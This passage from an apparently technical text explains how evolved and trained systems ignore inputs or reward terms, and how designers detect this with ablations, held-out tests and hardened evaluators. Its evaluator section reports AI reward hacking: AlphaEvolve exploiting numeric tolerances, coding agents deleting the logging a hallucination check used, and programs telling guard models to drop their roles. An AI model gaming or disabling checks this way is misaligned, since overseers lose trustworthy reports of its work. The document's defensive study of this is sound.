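To choose a parent, GEPA finds the best score any prompt has achieved on each example in a selection set. It keeps the prompts that match the best score on at least one example and removes the dominated ones. It then picks one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which that prompt is best. A would lead on nine examples and B on one, so GEPA would choose B 1 time in 10.

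Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's rule with two rules based on average score, using the same language model, Qwen3 8B, on four tasks. The original prompts averaged 48.8 per cent. Always rewriting the best prompt raised the average to 54.9, keeping a pool of the best four raised it to 54.0, and GEPA's rule raised it to 61.3. On a test of following instructions, always rewriting the best prompt lowered the score from 36.9 to 30.4. The comparison had no control that chose parents at random, so some of the gain may come from using a wider variety of parents rather than from tracking each example.

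*Beneath the Surface* (2026) notes that this rule can keep specialists available as parents. But GEPA uses averages at two other stages, which *AdaGEPA* (2026) describes. A new prompt enters the pool only if it beats its parent on a small batch of examples, and at the end GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average. If B were a child of A and the batch contained three of the ten tests, B would gain at most one and lose at least two, so GEPA would reject it before the parent-selection rule could keep it as a parent.

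A search that keeps both A and B still needs a way to combine their skills. GEPA has an optional merge step for systems with several prompts, which takes the better version of each prompt from two lines of descent. Merging raised the average score over six tasks from 65.2 to 66.4 per cent with GPT-4.1 Mini, but lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4 per cent with Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the merges came at the wrong time for Qwen3 8B.

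### Changing the goal during the run

A designer can also avoid adding the terms together by selecting for different goals in turn. According to *Evolution of Modularity*, a summary of a chapter from Alon's textbook, Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits and switched every 20 generations between goals that share the same subtasks. The circuits developed separate parts that matched the subtasks, and reached a given level of performance much faster than circuits evolved under a fixed goal.

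Unlike lexicase, this method gives the whole population the same goal at the same time. If the goal includes only tests 1 to 9 for 20 generations, B scores nothing and will probably disappear before the goal includes test 10 again.

In the retina task, the goals are "left and right" and "left or right". A network that always answers no stops scoring well when the goal changes from AND to OR, but a network that ignores one side can still score well.

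| Recogniser | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers no | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Always answers yes | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Uses the left half only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect for AND | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The two goals require opposite answers for half of the images, so no fixed recogniser can average more than 75 per cent. A recogniser that ignores the right half of each image already achieves this. Using both halves improves on it only if the population adapts quickly enough after each change of goal to score above 75 per cent for much of each phase. Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeated changes lead the population to a region where good solutions for each goal are close together, which would make this adaptation quick.

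In 2022, a team reported on LessWrong that it had mostly failed to replicate the retina result. Its networks didn't separate clearly into parts under either fixed or changing goals, even when the team tried different mutation rates, population sizes and selection rules. The team hadn't used Kashtan and Alon's exact selection method and was still working on a closer replication. It also hadn't tried to replicate the logic circuit experiment.

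The team suggested that switching repeatedly between the same two goals may favour networks finely tuned to that switch, which don't need separate parts. It also suggested that its search may have been unable to find the networks with separate parts. To prevent the fine-tuning, it proposed drawing each new goal from a large set built from the same subtasks and never reusing a goal. The replication measured only how the networks were organised, so its failure is not evidence that they ignored one side of the image.

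## Checking which inputs the evolved solution uses

A network can read both halves of an image without having separate parts for them, so the designer can't tell from its structure alone which inputs it uses. To find out, the designer can experiment on the finished candidate, starting with the easiest checks.

### Comparing the score with the baseline

A candidate that scores above the blind baseline for a channel, which is the best score possible without it, must be getting that channel's information somehow. In the "left and right" version of the retina task, the baseline for either half is 75 per cent, so a recogniser that gets 80 per cent of the 256 images right must use both halves. A candidate that scores at or below the baseline may still use the channel. For example, a recogniser that answers yes only when both halves are *invalid* uses the whole image but scores 50 per cent.

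The information can also come from a source that the designer didn't account for. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that Laura Grabowski's team evolved to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense whether there was a nutrient beneath them and whether to turn, but not whether the trail had ended. The team therefore expected even the best organism to walk one step too far and lose a little of its score. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping after a fixed number that matched the length of the trail. It would probably have failed on a longer trail, so whether the solution was good depends on whether the designer wanted it to work on other trails.

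### Shuffling one channel at a time

*Ablation* means removing, fixing or shuffling one input channel to see whether the behaviour changes. To shuffle the right half of the retina images, the designer keeps each left half with its correct answer and redistributes the right halves at random. Every right pattern still appears as often as before, but it is no longer related to the correct answer.

If the designer shuffles the right half, a recogniser that solves the whole task still classifies every image with an invalid left half correctly. It classifies only about half of the others correctly, so its score falls from 100 to 75 per cent.

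A recogniser that answers yes to every valid left half scores 75 per cent, and shuffling the right half doesn't change its score. If the designer shuffles the left half, the recogniser answers yes to a random half of the images. A quarter of its yes answers and three quarters of its no answers are then right, so it scores 50 per cent. The table gives the average over many shuffles.

| Recogniser | No shuffle | Right half shuffled | Left half shuffled |
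|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both halves | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Uses the left half only | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Always answers no | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The last two recognisers score the same on the original images, and their scores differ only when the left half is shuffled. Shuffling also reveals progress along the plateau. A recogniser that accepts just one of the eight valid left patterns still scores 75 per cent on the original images, but 71.9 per cent with the left half shuffled. Each further pattern it learns lowers the shuffled score by another 3.1 points.

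The designer should compare the answers as well as the scores, because shuffling an input that the solution uses can change its answers without changing its score. In the XOR task, a recogniser that answers yes to every valid left half scores 50 per cent before and after the left half is shuffled, although the shuffle changes half of its answers. If the recogniser ignored the left half, the shuffle would change none of them.

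Fixing a channel at one value is simpler than shuffling it, but the result depends on the value. If the designer replaces every left half with the same invalid pattern, the recogniser that uses only the left half answers no to everything and still scores 75 per cent. Someone who looked only at the score would wrongly conclude that the recogniser ignores the left half. With a valid pattern instead, it answers yes to everything and scores 25 per cent.

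Disabling parts of an evolved solution can reveal influences on its output that nobody had listed. Adrian Thompson evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip for 5,000 generations, until it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. He then disabled the elements that weren't connected to the main circuit, expecting no effect, and the chip's performance got worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to subtle electromagnetic coupling between the elements. The circuit also worked only at the laboratory's temperature, so temperature affected its output even though no wiring diagram would show it as an input.

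### When ablation misleads

Ablating one channel at a time can miss channels that carry the same signal. Suppose two cameras both photograph the right half of the image, and the recogniser accepts it if either camera shows a valid object. Switching off either camera alone doesn't lower the score, because the other still works. With both switched off, the recogniser always outputs no and scores 75 per cent, but a designer who tested the cameras only one at a time might conclude that it needs neither.

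Shuffling the camera's input works better here than switching the camera off. The shuffled input sometimes shows a valid object when the real one is invalid, which lowers the score to 87.5 per cent. But if the recogniser takes a majority vote of three cameras, shuffling one of them has no effect either. The designer has to apply the same shuffle simultaneously to every channel that carries the signal.

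A channel that matters only in rare cases can also look unused. Suppose a motor controller needs its temperature sensor only when the motor overheats, which happens in 1 test case out of 1,000. A random sample of 100 cases has a 90 per cent chance of containing no overheated motor, and shuffling a set of normal readings then changes no decision. Even if the designer uses 1,000 cases and one motor is overheated, shuffling typically makes the controller miss the real emergency and shut down a healthy motor. Those two mistakes lower the score by only 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to dismiss as noise. A better approach is to collect cases where the channel should decide the answer and run the test only on those.

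Shuffling can also cause the opposite error, exaggerating how much a network normally depends on a channel, when it creates inputs that could never occur. In the mushroom experiment, the signals for food and poison never fire together. Shuffling only one of them would sometimes make both fire, and selection never acted on how networks respond to that combination. A large drop in the score might then reflect a strange reaction to an impossible input.

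The designer can avoid this by shuffling linked channels together, or by shuffling a channel only among cases where the other channels have similar values. But if the other channels completely determine its value, the second kind of shuffle changes nothing. The problem doesn't arise with the two halves of the retina image, because every left pattern occurs with every right pattern.

### Changing the order and the test cases

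An evolved solution can use the order of the test cases as information, though designers rarely list order as an input. Running the same cases in several random orders shows whether a candidate depends on it. For example, a network that relies on food and poison alternating gets about half its decisions right once each item is equally likely to be food or poison.

Test inputs that never change are another such source. Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms adapt to high mutation rates without also letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise.

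Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared, so even the fastest ones passed the test. Shuffling the test inputs wouldn't have revealed this, because the inputs were all alike. To detect it, the designer would have to use inputs from the main environment.

Ofria did this, drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that speed up copying, and one that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. A second test would have cut that to 25 per cent, but selection could then have favoured organisms that performed the tasks less often. In the end, Ofria tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time,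 any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Fresh test cases must differ from the old ones in a relevant way. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, the search in which a language model rewrites programs, to 67 mathematical problems. One, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on an *n* × *n* grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. They prompted AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every *n*, but scored it only on perfect-square values of *n*.

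The search found optimal tilings for grids whose side length is a perfect square. For a 36 × 36 grid, the optimal tiling uses 45 tiles, compared with 70 for an easy construction. When the researchers ran one of these programs on every grid size, it was optimal for some of the other sizes but not all. Testing it on more perfect squares would not have revealed these failures. The instruction in the prompt did not compensate for leaving other sizes out of the tests.

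### Watching the behaviour

Some faults are obvious to anyone who looks at what the candidate does. When one of GenProg's candidate programs deleted the files that held the correct answers, the experimenters noticed that many perfect scores had suddenly appeared. The programs were still clearly broken, and the experimenters found the cause by inspecting them by hand.

A smoothly improving score can be just as misleading. The University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026) describes a student who evolved soft robots in a simulator. The best score rose over the generations and levelled off, as it would in a successful run. The student's supervisor knew the task was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the robot flying away because of a bug in the simulated physics.

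Watching a candidate's behavior can also reveal that it is missing an *output*. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. The arm's movements showed that this was because its main motor no longer worked. The arm was turning itself by slowly moving its elbow away from the target and whipping it back. It still ended in the correct position, so a score based only on final position would have hidden the fault.

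But a solution that looks wrong can work well. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and many approached it by spinning, while the well-known hand-designed controller follows a much straighter path. Spinning still worked at high motor speeds, where the hand-designed controller couldn't react quickly enough, and the spinning robots were less likely to get stuck in corners.

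Babak Hodjat had a similar surprise with a *multiplexer*, a task in which some input bits specify which of the others to output. The evolved solutions seemed to have too few rules to do this. The experimenters suspected a bug in the scoring and tested a solution on every possible case, but it was right each time. It relied on the order in which the software evaluated the rules, so it needed fewer of them.

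The networks that exploited the alternating mushrooms were also suspiciously small, so size alone can't distinguish a clever solution from an incomplete one. Testing the candidate on every possible case can distinguish them. A multiplexer with two selecting bits and four data bits has 64 cases. A candidate that ignores one data bit gets at least 8 of them wrong, and one that ignores a selecting bit gets at least 16 wrong, so a candidate with a perfect score must use all six bits.

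### Protecting the evaluator

These checks are only as reliable as the *evaluator*, the code that runs a candidate and computes its score. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied forces so large that the number representing the force overflowed and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

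Searches that use language models find such loopholes too. In *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao (2025), one of Georgiev's co-authors, writes that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits in their scoring code. For example, they asked it for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. The first evaluator counted distances as equal if they matched to high precision, so AlphaEvolve placed many corners in almost the same spot, where the evaluator could not tell the distances apart.

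The researchers then scaled each polygon to a fixed size and divided the error at each corner by the square of the shortest side, so a shortest side of 0.001 multiplies the error by a million. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance from it, but none with four, so the earlier apparent success had come entirely from the tolerance.

Other problems, such as finding the largest sofa that fits around a corner in a corridor, needed similar precautions. If the evaluator checked the sofa only at separate moments, the sofa could pass through a wall between those moments. The researchers therefore counted only the parts they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. Tao recommends using exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic, which tracks the range in which each true value must lie, and scoring uncertain measurements by their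 worst case. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) also treats writing evaluators whose scores reflect the intended mathematics as the mathematicians' job, not AlphaEvolve's.

An evaluator that contains a language model is harder to secure. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, the evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function, and could pay to question a cheap language model that had access to the function but was instructed not to reveal it. The best programs earned their scores by phrasing questions so that the model revealed the formula. The researchers then restricted the model to yes-or-no answers. This closed the loophole, but the answers were often wrong for the more complex functions.

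In another experiment, cheap language models played three guards in a logic puzzle, each with its own rules for lying. The program could ask two questions before choosing a door, and the best prize was $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood its convoluted questions. Later programs bypassed the puzzle by telling the models to drop their roles and answer truthfully, and they earned the full $110. If a short piece of ordinary code had followed the guards' rules in place of the models, the earlier program would have scored higher than the later ones.

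Candidates can also disable a check directly. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let coding agents built on a language model rewrite their own code, and kept an archive of the resulting versions. One experiment aimed to reduce hallucination, where a model reports things that didn't happen. One agent removed the logging that the hallucination check relied on, and so scored highly without solving the problem. Such exploits were more common when the agents could see the checking code.

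The AI company Sakana AI reported in 2025 that its "AI CUDA Engineer" had made programs for graphics processors run 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders could not reproduce the gains. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that a memory flaw in its scoring code had sometimes let the system skip the correctness test.

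Google Cloud's advice for AlphaEvolve includes safeguards against several of these exploits, such as keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see and checking that a candidate has changed only the code it is allowed to change. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding the scoring code helps, but it can't be enough. GenProg's mutations and Ofria's organisms couldn't read scoring code, and evolution still found the loopholes by trial and error.

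Google Cloud also advises running each program twice on the same input and comparing the outputs. An organism that performed a task half the time, like some of Ofria's, would give different results in half of these comparisons. Running time is another check, since a program that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answer in advance. When speed is the goal, as it was for Sakana, the designer first has to work out how fast a correct program could be.

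Google Cloud's advice to use fixed random seeds carries its own risk. Fixed seeds give every candidate the same "random" test inputs, which makes scores comparable, but Ofria's organisms evolved to detect unchanging inputs. Google Cloud therefore also tells users to validate the winners on held-out data after the search. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) similarly uses held-out tasks to measure how often agents improve an easily computed score without improving their results under more realistic evaluation.

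A designer can also test the evaluator by regularly giving it a program known to be wrong. Once the answer files were gone, a control program that returned nothing would also have received a perfect score, and the designer could have stopped the search in that generation.

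## Trained neural networks that ignore an input or a reward term

Evolutionary search produced every solution described so far, but most neural networks in use are trained by *gradient descent*. Training starts with random connection strengths and a *loss*, a function that measures how far the network's outputs are from the required ones. A program calculates how a tiny change in each connection strength would change the loss, moves all the strengths slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Gradient descent uses no population or selection, but the networks it trains can also ignore an input or part of their objective. The cause can again be a wrong preference, a plateau or a gap in the tests, except that here the training examples serve as the tests.

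### How gradients change the problem

Suppose a recogniser for the "left and right" retina task outputs 0.25 for every image, and any output below 0.5 counts as a no. A small change in its connections lowers the output to 0.24 when the left half is invalid. No answer changes, so selection on the share of correct answers doesn't favour the change. But the squared error falls by about 0.0025, and gradient descent can follow that slope from the first update. Gradient descent couldn't use the share of correct answers, because tiny changes to a network almost never affect it. The losses it uses are therefore nearly always graded, which removes one kind of plateau.

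The XOR version stays difficult because improving on the left half gains nothing while accuracy on the right half is at chance. Random starting connections usually put accuracy on the right half slightly off 0.5, so there is a small slope to follow. At an accuracy of 0.51, the slope is a fiftieth of what it would be if the recogniser judged the right half perfectly.

Gradients can also fade once the network has learned something useful. The usual loss for classification is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Each example pushes the network's output towards the correct answer with a strength of 1 − *p*. If the network gives two possible answers equal probability, *p* is 0.5 and so is the push. Once one feature of the input has raised *p* to 0.99, the push is only 0.01. Any second feature has to be learned from this smaller push, even if it would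 have worked just as well as the first.

### When one feature is enough

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with pictures made of a handwritten digit and a photograph, one above the other. In the first class, the digit was always a zero and the photograph always showed a car. In the second, the digit was always a one and the photograph always showed a truck. A network could classify every picture correctly using either half alone.

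After training on 50,000 of these pictures, the networks used only the digit. The researchers checked this by shuffling each half in turn, an ablation that also works on evolved candidates. They measured how well the outputs separated the two classes, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the digits lowered the score to 0.5, and shuffling the photographs left it at 1.0. Changing the photographs hardly changed the outputs themselves, so the photograph was an ignored channel.

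This tendency to settle on the simplest useful feature is called *simplicity bias*. To define "simple" exactly, Shah and colleagues also made artificial data with 50 numbers per example. A single threshold on the first number separates the two classes. Each of the other 49 numbers also separates them, but requires four thresholds because the classes alternate in five bands. Networks trained on these data used the first number and ignored the other 49.

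These are gaps in the tests, like the alternating mushrooms. A network that ignores the photograph makes no mistakes on the training data, so the loss doesn't favour one that uses it. The networks could have learned the harder features, since Shah and colleagues chose numbers of bands that gradient descent learns quickly. A designer who wanted the network to use the photograph could pair each digit equally often with cars and trucks and still base the label on the photograph. The blind baseline for the photograph would then fall from 100 to 50 per cent.

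Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. They made the first number uninformative in 10 per cent of examples, so a network that used only that number could be right at most 95 per cent of the time. The banded numbers still allowed a perfect score, but the networks kept relying on the first number alone. Here the loss did favour the ignored features, so the search must be at fault. Fading gradients can't be the whole explanation, because examples that can't be classified from the first number keep *p* low and continue to produce gradients. A large network may memorise those examples individually, which would remove their gradients without teaching it to use the bands.

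Two standard remedies can fail on these data. One is to train several networks and combine their answers, which helps little if they all rely on the same feature. The other is adversarial training, in which the network also learns from inputs altered to mislead it.

All of this evidence comes from data designed to have one easy feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations relied on such data because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in ordinary images. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, much smaller than those in commercial use. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can do harm even when groups are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut, because one group is more complex for the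 network than another.

### Vision-language models with the image removed

A vision-language model answers written questions about images. The wording of a question often contains clues to the answer, so a model could learn to rely on the text and ignore the image. The simplest check is to remove the image and ask the same questions.

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open-weight models answered 40 to 69 per cent of the basic questions correctly with the image, and 5 to 9 per cent without it. These models must have been using the image for most of their correct answers.

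The open models' accuracy fell to between 10 and 16 per cent when the questions were rewritten directly from the image, with none of the original text. The best-known commercial models did better, at 27 to 38 per cent. The original wording probably helped the models find the relevant part of the image, since text alone was nearly useless for both sets of questions. The new questions may also be harder, as the paper acknowledges.

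A yes-or-no benchmark needs more careful reading. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on 300 cases:

| Image | Accuracy | "Yes" cases found | "No" cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Partly black, milder setting | 88% | 78% | 99% |
| Partly black, stronger setting | 78% | 61% | 95% |
| Removed | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Without an image, LLaVA answered no to every question and was right half the time, because half the correct answers were no. Most of the models in the comparison did much the same. The baseline for a model that can't see the image is therefore 50%. When the images were partly blackened, LLaVA lost only 6 points at the milder setting, so a high score is weak evidence that a model examines the whole picture.

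Multiple-choice questions have a different baseline because the answer options can reveal the answer. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, therefore includes some runs without the image and others with the image and answer options but no question.

Removing an image can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the missing information. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared LLaVA with Vicuna, the language model it was built from, on school and science questions that need no image. Both received identical text, but LLaVA consistently did worse. Part of the drop in an image-removal test could therefore come from giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. Pairing each question with an image from another question would avoid this, but the image would sometimes be misleading.

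### Reward models and the prompt

A *reward model* is a network that scores a language model's responses, so that the score can serve as the objective in later training. It receives a prompt and a response. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where people have said which response they prefer. The training method converts the two scores *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> into a probability that the first response is better:

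*P* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

Training a reward model raises the probability it gives to the preferred response in each pair. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can leave the prompt unused. Most pairs of responses appear only once in the training data, under one prompt, so a network can lower the loss by learning which responses people like without reading any prompts.

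*Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023) describes a network meant to take a prompt and two responses and output how much better the first response is. The developers trained it to give a high output for a good response followed by a bad one, and a low output for the reverse. The network learned to ignore the second response, because the quality of the first was enough to get both cases right. The developers fixed this by adding pairs in which a response was compared with itself. A network that ignores the second response gives "good versus bad" and "good versus good" the same output, so it could no longer fit the training data.

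Mao and colleagues tested how the prompt affects ordinary reward models' scores by replacing it with other prompts from the same dataset. In QRM-Llama3-8B, the difference in score between the preferred and rejected responses stayed centred near its original value. This shows that much of the preference came from the responses alone. However, a random prompt usually makes both responses irrelevant, so it's not obvious which should score higher, and preferring the better-written one is reasonable.

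A stricter test changes the prompt so that a different response is right. *RMGAP* (2026) takes several responses in different styles and writes a prompt asking for each style. For example, a short, formal definition of armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a longer, casual explanation is paired with a request from a safety workshop for teenagers. Three reward models from the Skywork series chose the right response in 65 to 70 per cent of comparisons. If the benchmark compares each pair of responses under both prompts, a model that ignores the prompt is right half the time. The Skywork models therefore used the prompt to some extent, but their scores were closer to 50 per cent than to 100.

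In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write eight solutions to each maths problem and a reward model pick one. They counted how often the chosen solution was right, then repeated the selection with the question deleted and with questions shuffled between solutions. The table gives the average percentage correct over four benchmarks.

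| Reward model | No selection | Question present | Question removed | Questions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama, scores whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scores each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the reward models kept 61 to 89 per cent of their improvement over no selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' scores depend mainly on whether a solution is coherent and little on the problem statement. But the last column shows that the models do use the question when there is one. With the wrong question, three of the four gave no improvement, and the two Llama models did worse than no selection. Changing only the numbers in a question also altered the scores considerably.

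The difference probably arises because a maths solution repeats much of its question. The reward model can recover the numbers and the aim from the solution's first few lines, so deleting the question removes only one of two sources of this information. This is a limitation of the test as much as of the reward models.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found another sign that reward models use the prompt. Across prompts, each model's average score for the responses to a prompt had a correlation of between 0.40 and 0.58 with the average human rating. The correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when they replaced every prompt with the same general instruction. The models apparently need the prompt to judge how good the responses to it are overall. Mao and colleagues instead measured the gap between two responses to one prompt, so both results can be true of the same reward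 model.

The usual losses and benchmarks can't detect whether a reward model's scores for a prompt are too high or too low overall, because adding 10 to every score for one prompt changes no comparison between responses to that prompt. The overall level matters when someone uses the scores to pick the best responses from a large collection with many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore added a term for the squared difference between a prompt's average score and its average human rating. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the best-scoring 30 per cent of responses were rated 0.118 points higher with the term than without it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Accuracy *within* prompts was slightly lower, at 75.3 per cent instead of 76.1, so a designer who relied on the usual benchmark would have chosen the worse model for this purpose.

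Mao and colleagues' remedy is to change which examples the reward model learns from. For each pair of responses, they estimate how strongly the model prefers one regardless of the prompt. In each round, they train on the pairs where this preference is weak and return the others to the pool for later rounds. They report that this improves both the reward model's performance on new prompts and the language models trained with it.

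Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use a separate network to reconstruct the prompt from the response, and add a term that lowers the response's reward when the reconstruction error is large. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, from 83.22 to 86.83 per cent.

The reconstruction error is also a proxy, and Lu and colleagues had to limit it. A refusal to answer a dangerous request can look off-topic, so they switch off the reconstruction term when it conflicts too strongly with the human preference. The prompt would presumably also be easy to reconstruct from a response that merely repeats it, so the term is safer as a small addition than as the main objective.

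### Training on several rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces an output, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. Developers often train language models on several rewards at once, such as correctness, format and length. Each reward is a term in a cost function, and a model can ignore a term just as an evolved candidate can.

Many developers train models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

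*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward that varies most can dominate this calculation. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training responds almost entirely to the second reward.

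In one experiment, models were trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all.

The two example outputs in the paper make the cause fairly clear. One is simplified English from the GRPO model, which scores 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The other is a real Japanese translation, which scores 0.40 and 0.69. The total reward was therefore higher for the wrong output, 1.56 against 1.09, and more training would have made things worse. The translation would have the higher total only if the weight on readability were cut from 1 to below about 0.2 (0.12/0.59), so a modest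 change of weight wouldn't have reversed the order.

Ichihara and colleagues remedy this by dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them. The Llama model then scored 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability. They also used another language model, not involved in training, to compare each method's translations with those of the original model. The new method's translations won 68.8 per cent of these comparisons, and GRPO's won 35.6 per cent. With a different starting model, GRPO's translations won 66.0 per cent even though their accuracy score had fallen, so neglecting one reward doesn't always ruin the result.

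### When a smaller weight doesn't help

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report the best-documented case of an easy reward crowding out a harder one. They trained language models to solve maths problems with two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, for answering correctly and for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). In one of the smaller models, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while the correctness reward fell. This happened with both GRPO and their own method, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, as Ichihara and colleagues' method does, and then rescales the sum.

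One correction is to give length a smaller weight. Liu and colleagues tried weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for length in a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong responses to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model clearly began to write longer responses only at 0.25.

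They then gave a response the length reward only if its answer was also correct. The table shows the results on AIME.

| Training | Correct answers | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

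Both methods made the model less accurate than before training when the rewards were separate. GDPO with the conditional reward made it more accurate and still removed most of the overlong responses. Changing the weight of the conditional reward also had a steadier effect than changing the weight of the original reward.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of the smaller weights to the difference in difficulty between the rewards. Going by the table, the weighted sum itself also seems to have been partly at fault. With GDPO, the conditional reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points but worsened the length result by 12.1 points. If the length reward has weight *w*, the sum is higher for the more accurate model only if 4.6 > 12.1*w*, or *w* < 0.38. The weights of 0.75 and 0.5 are above this threshold and 0.25 is below it. This is only a rough check, because it uses benchmark results in place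 of the training rewards, and the same calculation for GRPO gives a threshold of 0.11.

GRPO's normalisation can also cancel the weight. Suppose the model writes two wrong answers and only one is short enough. Their rewards are *w* and 0, which normalisation turns into advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 for any positive *w*, so a weight of 0.25 pushes the model towards brevity as strongly as a weight of 1. The conditional reward gives both wrong answers 0, so it doesn't push the model towards brevity here. Liu and colleagues also used a sampling method meant to avoid uninformative groups, so this case may have been less common in their training than in plain GRPO.

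Because the conditional reward is a hard constraint, it gives no credit for brevity until the model can answer some questions correctly. It therefore suits a model that already solves part of the task, such as the 7-billion-parameter model, which answered more than half of the AIME problems correctly before training.

Training can also stall after the model has met the easy reward. *COPO* (2025) describes this happening when a format reward is combined with a correctness reward. The model quickly learns the required format while its reasoning stays poor. Soon every answer in a group has the right format and the wrong result, so all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Increasing the weight on correctness can't help because no answer in the group has received the correctness reward.

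Models sometimes neglect the easier reward. Liu and colleagues also trained a model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, correctness improved as much as with GDPO, but none of the model's outputs in the final test had the right format, compared with 76 per cent when the division was kept. The division may help because it enlarges the advantage in groups where the answers differ only in format. Without it, those small differences may have little effect on training compared with differences in correctness.

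Adding a reward can work well when it doesn't conflict with the existing ones. In a programming task, Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors. On one set of contest problems, the share of faulty programs fell from 13.2 to 2.5 per cent under GDPO, and the share of tests passed barely changed.

Another approach is to adjust the weights during training, as stepwise adaptation of weights does in evolutionary search. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) increase a reward's weight when the reward is far from its target, fluctuates or has stopped improving, and reduce it once the model has reached the target. They report that, compared with fixed weights, this balanced the rewards better and improved results on reasoning, writing with citations and open-ended tasks. Like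 stepwise adaptation, it could override a weight that the designer deliberately set low.

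## What evolved cases show about the objectives of learned systems

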